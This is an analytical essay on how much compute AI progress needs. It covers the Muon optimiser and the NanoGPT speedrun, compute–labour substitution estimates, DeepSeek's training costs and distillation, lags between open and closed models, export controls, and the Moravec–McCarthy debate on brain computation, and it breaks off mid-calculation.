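Muon is a recent idea whose history is mostly public. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, published code that trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2 in the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100s. In *modded-nanogpt*, an online contest started by the researcher Keller Jordan, people compete to do the same job faster. They must train the model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, using eight H100s. A 45-minute run takes six chip-hours and costs about $12, so a student can afford many failed attempts.

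Jordan developed Muon, an optimiser, for contests of this kind. An optimiser is a rule for adjusting a network's parameters. The usual one, AdamW, scales the change to each parameter separately, while Muon works on a whole table of parameters at once. The raw change to such a table tends to be strong in a few directions and weak in the rest, though the weak directions may also be worth learning from. Muon makes the change about equally strong in every direction.

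To do this exactly, a computer would have to split the table into its separate directions, which is slow. Muon uses an approximation that needs only matrix multiplication, the operation accelerators do best. It first shrinks the table so that no direction has a strength *s* above 1, then applies the following formula five times:

$$s \;\to\; 3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

A direction that starts at 0.1 goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. One that starts ten times larger, at 1, ends at 0.70.

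Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the new optimiser improved the contest's speed record by a factor of 1.35. It also cut the record in a small image-recognition contest from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on a single GPU. These are small gains on tiny models, and many optimisers have looked good at that size without proving useful beyond it.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI then paid for further work on Muon. In *AdamW or Muon?*, lucaslingle reports that Moonshot found Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW. Moonshot had also rescaled Muon's steps to match the typical size of AdamW's. This lets developers keep the settings they tuned for AdamW, according to the documentation of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks. PyTorch now includes both Jordan's version and Moonshot's.

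In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion for each token. Moonshot trained it with Muon on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or $5 million at the same prices as before. Training at this scale caused a new problem that nobody would have needed to solve to win the contest. Some of the numbers inside the attention layers grew out of control, and Moonshot had to add a step to limit them.

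K2 shows that Muon works in a very large model, but not that it halves the cost of one. Moonshot would have had to train K2 again with AdamW to show that. Feedbagel's *Systematic Evaluation of Deep Learning Optimizers Reveals Limited Speedup Over AdamW* summarises a comparison of ten optimisers, which found that many of the large claimed gains came from using poorly tuned versions of AdamW as the baseline. With fair tuning, the advantage of the best new optimisers shrank as models grew, to only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon can also shorten training. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from the company Essential AI, found that Muon wastes less data than AdamW when each training step covers a very large batch of text. Larger batches let a developer divide the work among more chips and finish sooner, which is most useful to developers with the most chips.

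*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* puts the contest's record at 3 minutes in January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds that autumn. In *N-gram hinted language modeling*, Brunborg (2026) announced a cut from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 on October 28, 2026, about 400 times faster than the original 45 minutes. A run now costs three cents. Most of the earlier records that Brunborg lists took less than 5 per cent off the time, but this one made training six times as fast. The program looks up n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens, and gives them to the network as hints so that the network doesn't have to learn them. The trick may help large models much less, because they have plenty of room to learn common sequences themselves.

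The contest also provides a rare count of failures. In 2026 the company Prime Intellect set AI agents to work on a version of it limited to the optimiser. They beat the human record, but needed about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours, which would cost around $30,000 to $40,000 at a few dollars an hour. The agents struggled to find new ideas, and people soon overtook them. Humans presumably waste fewer runs, but my assumption of a hundred failures per success may still be too low when the search is mostly trial and error.

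### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Economists describe this trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much research comes out of given amounts of compute *K* and labour *L*:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weight γ sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, sets how easily one can replace the other. Suppose the two have equal weight, both start at 1, and labour then grows tenfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, both exponents are −1, and research output becomes

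$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.55} \approx 1.8$$

Ten times the researchers get less than twice as much done. More of them hardly help, because the labour term can only shrink to zero, which leaves a maximum of 2. Other values of σ give very different results:

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
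| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

A thousandfold increase in labour is plausible if AI systems can do the work of researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for that reason. They collected wages, headcounts, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If σ is 2, a 1 per cent fall in the price of compute relative to wages should lead a company to use 2 per cent more compute per employee. They could therefore estimate σ from how much compute per employee had changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages.

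This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour can replace compute quite easily. But a researcher may need experiments close to the size of the latest models, and those get more expensive as the models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. The elasticity was then −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

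The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Worse, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this makes the number of experiments the same for every company in every year, so the estimate depends entirely on changes in headcount. A constant ratio is unlikely. For example, OpenAI's final training run shrank between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 while its research budget grew.

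Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, argued in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that compute need not hold research back. In his view, elasticities measured elsewhere in the economy may not apply to AI research, and low ones are implausible. An elasticity of 0.5, for example, would mean that an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could only double the rate of progress. Davidson thinks they would speed it up much more by designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and learning more from small models. More efficient algorithms would also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

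That last point fails if the experiments have to be near the frontier. As Whitfill and Wu note, a better algorithm improves the final model and the experiments in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't rise. The rest of Davidson's case is stronger. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.8, compute and labour are still complements, but a thousand times the labour gives eight times the output.

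Economists have not resolved the matter since. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with human labour and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental compute out of its model but notes that it could limit progress.

### How much compute does good judgement save?

A more direct approach is to give different researchers the same chip and compare their results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this with 24 human experts and 20 AI models on eight research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Each participant had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. The participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code for all of them, so differences in programming skill mattered little.

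Jaffe and Sherburn measured judgement in terms of compute. If the best expert on a problem needed 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

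Good choices can evidently save a lot of experimental compute, at least on small problems. But a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score on the same chip in half the time, which doesn't imply that half as many chips would be enough. Final scores have also risen much more slowly than the multiplier, doubling only every 14.6 months. Models have become much faster at matching an expert's result, but have improved much less at surpassing it.

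Extra thinking seems to replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 reason at length between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the total cost rose by 53 per cent, and the gain could have been due to chance. Researchers also need fewer experiments if they can predict the results. In a separate test, models read descriptions of experiments from the main study and predicted their scores. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the highest accuracy that random variation allows.

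These problems are much easier to learn from than frontier research because each has a clear score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, the multipliers fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. None of the problems needed more than one chip, so the results provide little evidence about ideas that work or fail only on thousands of chips.

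Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature, and it found none with a truly new component. Most combined or tuned known methods. The human experts' submissions had no truly new component either, so a week or so with one GPU may not be enough to invent one.

Labour cost far more than computing here. Forty hours on the H100 cost $100, but the average expert attempt cost $9,123, most of it salary. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 in total. At a frontier company, chips cost several times as much as staff, so better judgement is worth more there, if it carries over to large experiments.

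### An age of research?

In November 2025, Sutskever claimed that AI was returning to an age of research. He based this partly on past discoveries that needed little compute. AlexNet used two GPUs, and he argued that even the first reasoning models did not use the most compute in the world. In his view, scaling had crowded out other ideas so much that there were more companies than ideas. Research needs some compute, but he doubted that it needs the largest amount anyone can assemble.

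Barnett's catalogue supports Sutskever on the early ideas, and less clearly on recent ones. Muon also supports him if one counts only its discovery and not Moonshot's work. But his claim is about a still undiscovered principle that would let a machine learn as efficiently as a person, and nobody can estimate how much compute it would take to find. The experiment may need one GPU, or the principle may show up only in very large models.

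Sutskever also defended the budget of his own company, Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $3 billion. He argued that larger rivals have less left for research than their total budgets suggest, because they also serve customers and employ large product teams. Anthropic's accounts have since weakened that argument. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, $3 billion would have covered about three months of compute for training, research and internal use.

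Other companies built around new ideas have raised similar sums. Yann LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build models that learn how the physical world works. In March 2026, the company announced that it had raised about $1 billion. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to develop systems that learn from their own experience. It announced about $1.1 billion in funding in April.

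Investors think that a few well-known researchers might find something the large laboratories have missed. That judgement is based on the researchers' exceptional records and isn't evidence that their methods work. The size of the investments doesn't prove that discovery costs a billion dollars either, since the money also has to pay for salaries and for building whatever the researchers discover. If spent entirely on chips at $2 an hour, $1 billion would buy either about 5,000 experiments of the median size in Barnett's 2024 entries or one final training run of about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The training run would leave no money for experiments to decide what to train.

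## How cheaply can others match the frontier later?

A company trying to match an existing model can skip much of this searching, because the leaders have already shown what works. The best-known example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model that did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many tests, and published the cost of the training run.

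V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the later stages of training took 5,000:

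$$14.8 \times 180{,}000 + 119{,}000 + 5{,}000 \approx 2.79\ \text{million chip-hours}$$

At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million.

The number of chip-hours is believable. The run took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, so each chip ran at about 35 per cent of the H100's 16-bit peak. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours from standard formulas and concludes that V3 follows the scaling laws. V3 was cheap to train partly because it uses only an eighteenth of its parameters for each token.

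But the $5.6 million covers only the final run. DeepSeek excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". The figure also excludes salaries and the work on the early version of its reasoning model, R1, that DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason. Nor does it include the price of buying the chips. At the H100's release price, 2,048 chips would have cost $70 million.

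R1 itself, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, cost even less: $294,000, or 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each, according to the paper on R1 published in *Nature* that September. This paid for reinforcement learning and for producing some of the training data. Since R1 was built on top of V3, a company starting from nothing would have had to pay for both, or about $5.9 million, not counting experiments.

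### An expected point on a curve

A week after R1 came out, Nvidia's shares fell about 17 per cent in a day. Investors were asking whether American companies needed to spend billions on computing power, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek’s V4 model will run on Huawei chips*.

Dario Amodei replied within days in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, calling V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. The American models compared with V3 were up to a year older, so a fourfold saving was normal. He also judged V3 somewhat worse than those models, by about the difference that halving the compute would make. A model on the trend should therefore have cost about an eighth as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3's final run cost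 a bit less than a fifth as much, a smaller saving than the trend predicts.

Amodei runs a competitor, and nobody outside Anthropic can check the Sonnet figure. But his fourfold guess is reasonable because it falls within the range of independent estimates of how fast training has become more efficient.

He also compared the two companies' total resources. According to press reports, DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, 24 times as many as it used to train V3. They would have cost about $1 billion. If the reports were right, DeepSeek was spending on the same scale as the American laboratories, and $5.6 million was a small part of its spending.

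R1 impressed Amodei less than V3 did. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising the spending on it from $0.1 million to $1 million still brought large gains, so any company with a good pretrained model could afford to catch up. He expected this to end as everyone spent more on it.

### DeepSeek's later bills

DeepSeek's record since then supports Amodei. On April 24, 2026, it released a preview of V4, whose larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. V4-Pro scored 52 on the April version of Artificial Analysis' intelligence index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60 (*Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). The American government estimated that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the best American models.

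DeepSeek took no outside money before 2026. Daily Sabah's *DeepSeek reportedly valued at over $50B after 1st funding round* puts its first round at about $7.4 billion, enough to repeat V3's final training run 1,300 times. Weeks later, DeepSeek was talking to investors about a second round to build its own data centres and buy chips (The Decoder's *DeepSeek needs more cash*). It was also designing its own inference chip.

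In September, AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) reported that DeepSeek was ordering 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The order was worth an estimated $2.56 billion, or $16,000 a chip. DeepSeek also plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but they agree that DeepSeek is buying a very large amount of computing power.

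Much of that spending goes to serving customers. DeepSeek made a 75 per cent discount on V4-Pro permanent, which left it about 11 times cheaper than GPT-5.5 for the text a user sends and 35 times cheaper for the text the model writes, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Low prices attract users, and serving them takes chips. DeepSeek's later spending is therefore good evidence that serving users is expensive, but weaker evidence of what it costs to match a frontier model.

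### Why followers pay less

A company that matches the frontier later saves mainly on the search for methods. DeepSeek describes the design of its V3 model in detail, so another company can copy the parts that worked without testing the alternatives.

Knowing that something is possible helps others match it, even when the leader publishes little. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. With only an outline of its design, a small academic team built a rival within seven months. It scored 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold's 90, and probably used about half the computation. Several companies also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing o1.

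Computation also gets cheaper over time. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, a company that trains eighteen months after the leader spends about a third less, even if it copies the leader's method exactly.

These savings have limits. The leaders can also read DeepSeek's papers, and an improvement that both sides adopt does not change the gap between them. Companies that copy methods still need to run experiments, and MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their research compute on them. Epoch AI points out that even a company that learned a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the rival kept improving.

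### Learning from the leader's answers

Distillation helps a follower much more than it helps a leader. Strictly, it means training a "student" model on the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. An outsider who pays for access to a closed model usually sees only the finished text, but training on that also works, because the text contains worked solutions that the student would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

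Training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one doesn't take much text. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. At roughly 5,000 tokens each, that is 4 billion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion in V3's pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, and R1 scored 79.8. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 28.9, so a small network can't learn everything from the larger one.

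In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using Claude's outputs to train their own models on a large scale, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from its exchanges, assuming 10,000 tokens each. At $25 per million tokens, Anthropic's price for Opus output at the time, that would have cost at most $2.5 million, less than 2 per cent of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year.

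Anthropic has since reported larger numbers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (October 2026). It named seven Chinese laboratories and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. If those exchanges were also 10,000 tokens long, they would total 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of V3's training text.

Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in these accusations, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the models gained from them. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a follower's compute several times more effective across a broad range of tasks, though it doubts that the gain reaches tenfold. It guesses that the gain is much larger on a narrow task. Distilled models tend to do worse on tests of general knowledge, and a model that must reason in many settings probably still needs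 reinforcement learning of its own.

Distillation also requires a teacher model. A follower that pays $2.5 million for Claude's answers would have nothing to copy if Anthropic had not spent billions on Claude. Anthropic could also keep its best model to itself or sell it only to selected customers.

### How long does a lead last?

Followers that publish their models' parameters are the easiest to measure, because anyone can test an open-weight model. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, compared them with closed models in December 2026. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Raschka measures the lag as the time between an open model's release and that of the earliest closed model with at least the same score.

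The best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. It came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to score as high. It was still the best open model on December 3, which put open models 93 days behind closed ones. At release, Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind.

Other measurements mostly give longer lags:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
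|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks a model can finish | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General capability | About 6 months |
| AISI, on GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

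CAISI and AISI are the American and British governments' AI testing bodies, and GLM-5.2 is a model that Z.ai released in June 2026.

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, similarly thought Moonshot's previous model did better on benchmarks than in practice, and put it at least four months behind the frontier and probably six. All these figures count from the day a closed model goes on sale, although its maker may have had it for months by then.

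A lag of a few months still corresponds to a large difference in compute. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows 5-fold a year and better methods triple what they get from it, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. The leaders then have 15<sup>4/12</sup>, or about 2.5 times, as much effective compute as a follower four months behind, and about 4.9 times as much as one seven months behind. Epoch AI thinks many Chinese companies have about a tenth of the leaders' actual compute. These companies must therefore be getting two to four times as much from each unit of compute, which is roughly what Epoch AI would expect from distillation.

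### What do the export controls show?

Since October 2022 the American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Supporters and opponents of these controls both cite DeepSeek as evidence.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may have sped up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use scarce chips more efficiently. Amodei disagreed. He thought DeepSeek had not been much shorter of chips than its American rivals, and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. In his view, the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, and would really be tested when the frontier required millions.

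V3 is weak evidence about whether the export controls work. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so the controls had not cut off its supply of capable chips. Chinese companies can also get around the controls through the distillation that Anthropic describes, by smuggling chips, or by renting them abroad. Nobody can observe how far these companies would have got with free access to Nvidia's best chips.

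The controls have mattered, but they clearly haven't stopped Chinese companies from matching American models some months later. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, or 7 on average. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites a remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that his company's problem is the bans on advanced chips, not money.

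The shortage now affects prices too. When DeepSeek launched V4, it expected to cut V4-Pro's price once Huawei could deliver its new systems in large numbers, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips*. Huawei's 950PR is better than the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China after the rules tightened, but worse than Nvidia's H200. American policy is only one cause of the shortage. Beijing blocked imports of the H20, and in April the H200 had not reached China although both governments had approved its export.

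Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded with inference but struggle with training. Huawei said its chips did part of DeepSeek V4's training. V5 will be a better test, if DeepSeek does train it on Huawei chips.

### How fast does a fixed capability get cheaper?

For someone who only wants to use a model, the relevant cost is the price of an answer. In a March 2025 study, Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per token at which any model reached a given benchmark score, such as GPT-4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4 on the science questions fell 40-fold a year.

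In a newer example, o3's best score on ARC-AGI-1 cost about $4,500 per puzzle by ARC Prize's estimate. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent at $11.64 per puzzle, a 390-fold fall in cost.

These rates are far higher than the threefold to sixfold yearly savings that most studies find in training, because models get smaller, chips get cheaper, serving software gets better and competition reduces profit margins, all at the same time. The price per token can also mislead. A provider may sell at a loss to win customers, and a model that writes three times as many tokens per task costs three times as much per task as its token price suggests.

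Xiao, Cai and colleagues measured the shrinking of models in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2025). They define a model's density as

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{parameters a reference model would need for the same score}}{\text{parameters the model actually has}}$$

A 4-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. The highest density among open models doubled about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a model released a year later needs about an eleventh as many parameters to reach the same score. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the cost of an answer falls by about the same factor.

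The compute needed for training falls too, though by less than the smaller model size alone would suggest, because developers improve small models by training them on more data per parameter. Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. A model with an eleventh of the parameters and the same amount of data per parameter would take 121 times less compute to train. With 3.1 times as much data per parameter, it would take about 39 times less. That is a far larger reduction than the yearly ones found in studies of training, but the best small models are often distilled from large ones, and this calculation leaves out the compute used for the large one.

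Anyone who downloads an open-weight model pays nothing for training but still has to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, whose recommended setup for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 accelerators. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost $1.1 million a year. On Artificial Analysis' index, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below it. Most people who could legally download the strongest open model will instead rent access to it from a company with a data centre.

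### Cheaper for the leaders too

Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of falling costs. More people can afford a given capability (the access effect), and everyone, including the leaders, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

Amodei's essay illustrates both with made-up numbers. In its example, a $1 million model solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Then someone finds a method that makes training ten times as efficient. A company with $10 million can now solve 60 per cent of the tasks, which used to cost $100 million. But the company with $100 million can now solve 80 per cent, so the smaller company is still 20 percentage points behind.

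For this reason, Pilz, Heim and Brown expect large investors to keep discovering new capabilities first, while older ones spread. If the new method is scale-dependent, their lead grows. It shrinks only if performance has a ceiling. After two more tenfold gains, both companies in the example would solve every task, and the larger budget would no longer give an advantage on that test.

Customers seem to value the most advanced models. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were open-weight in August 2026. But closed models had taken 96 per cent of the revenue there between May and September 2025. According to the newsletter Interconnects, open models greatly reduce the cost of tasks that AI can already do, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

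Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) make the opposite forecast in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They argue that returns to compute diminish so strongly that even companies whose compute grows exponentially faster will end up with little advantage in capability over "meek" models, which are trained on a small, fixed budget.

The refitted Chinchilla formula shows how this could happen. Suppose that a leader starts with 1,000 times a meek developer's compute and increases its own 5-fold every year. The meek developer never spends more, but chips give it 1.3 times as much compute a year, and better methods make both sides' compute go 3 times as far each year:

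| Year | Leader's compute advantage | Difference in loss | Meek model's reducible error, relative to the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 times | 0.114 | 3.4 times |
| 5 | 840,000 times | 0.044 | 11 times |
| 10 | 710 million times | 0.014 | 38 times |

The difference in loss almost disappears, even though the leader's advantage in compute becomes enormous. (No company could really pay for ten years of such growth.) But the last column shows that the leader makes fewer and fewer avoidable errors relative to the meek model. In long tasks, where one mistake can ruin the result, that ratio may matter more than the difference. The forecast depends on what people want AI for. A model that is nearly perfect at summarising emails leaves little room for a better one, but in mathematical research or competition with another company's AI, a small advantage could decide the outcome.

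The argument also applies only to a fixed task, predicting a given kind of text. The leading developers have repeatedly changed the task, most recently by adding reinforcement learning. The measured lag has so far stayed at several months, without steadily shrinking. Epoch AI found that open models trailed the frontier by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

### A network with seven million parameters

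The most extreme example of cheap success is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal described in *Less is More* (2025). It has 7 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as V3. Training it for the ARC puzzles takes a few days on four H100s, which costs a few hundred dollars in chip time.

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A language model writes its answer one token at a time and can't easily correct an early mistake. The Tiny Recursive Model instead keeps a complete draft of the answer and a set of working notes. It runs the same small network several times to update the notes, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. It therefore does a lot of computation with very few parameters.

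The model scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, better than DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 4, a much larger model from xAI, reached 16 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. In November 2026, thirteen months later, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent on the same test.

A model built on a good idea thus outscored several others that had cost thousands of times as much, but only for a while and only on one kind of problem. The Tiny Recursive Model can't read an instruction or write a sentence. It trains on the example grids from the puzzles it will be tested on, with up to a thousand altered copies of each, so it needs more training for each new set of puzzles. The same design also learned to solve 87 per cent of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. Most language models solve none of them, while an ordinary Sudoku program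 solves them all on a laptop with no training.

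## Does the human brain show that much less computing is enough?

The Tiny Recursive Model needs little computation partly because it does only one kind of task. The human brain is a better example for anyone who thinks AI could be much cheaper, since one brain can learn both chemistry and carpentry. General intelligence evidently doesn't need much power, because the brain runs on about 20 watts, a fiftieth of what a single AI chip draws at full load. Over thirty years that comes to about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, or $440 of electricity at the price Epoch AI assumes for an American data centre. Training DeepSeek's V3 used roughly 500 times as much electricity, if each chip drew about a kilowatt. A person also learns from far less text than a language model.

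However, the brain's low power consumption shows only that it is very efficient, which matters for chip design, and not that it computes little. If the brain performs an enormous number of operations on its 20 watts, a better algorithm alone might not let ordinary chips match it cheaply.

### Raw power or better programs?

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Hans Moravec, then a student at Stanford, argued that AI was progressing slowly because its computers were far too weak. He assumed that a person has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. The PDP-10, a typical computer at a major AI laboratory, could handle at most 10 million bits a second. Moravec rounded the gap to a factor of a million and expected cheaper electronics to close it within ten years.

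He thought the shortage forced researchers to look for clever shortcuts that might not exist. It was like trying to design the perfect aeroplane from first principles. With a strong enough engine, even a bad aeroplane flies, and its builders can then improve it by experiment.

John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, replied the same month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought the computers of the time could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough, and that even a billion times more computing power might not be enough without new ideas. But he granted that the shortest route might include Moravec's million-fold increase in power.

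His best objection was that a slow computer can do the same calculation as a fast one, given enough time. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about two days, to do everything the human visual system does to one picture. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If computing power were all he lacked, he should have been able to show a program that saw as well as a person, only very slowly.

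Neither Moravec nor McCarthy changed his mind. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), Moravec wrote that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to get full intelligence from the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human skill is unconscious and takes a great deal of computation. In *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, McCarthy (2007) still held that the computers of the 1970s had been "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". If a program needed a lot of computation to match a person, he took that as a sign that its designers didn't understand the task. His example was Go, and he suggested that programs played it badly because they couldn't divide the board into parts as people do. The programs that beat the best players about nine years later relied on large-scale search and learning instead.

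Image recognition shows how each of them could be partly right. The image-recognition network ResNet-152 takes about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify a picture and about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, according to figures cited in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Ignoring its tiny memory, a PDP-10 running at a million operations a second would have needed about three hours to classify the picture and about 300,000 years to train the network. McCarthy's computer was almost fast enough to run a good program but far too slow to find one by learning, and nobody has written an equally good one by hand.

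### How many operations does a brain perform?

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) makes a better-known estimate. It starts with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand fairly well what it does and engineers have written programs that do similar work. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

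$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9\ \text{instructions per second}$$

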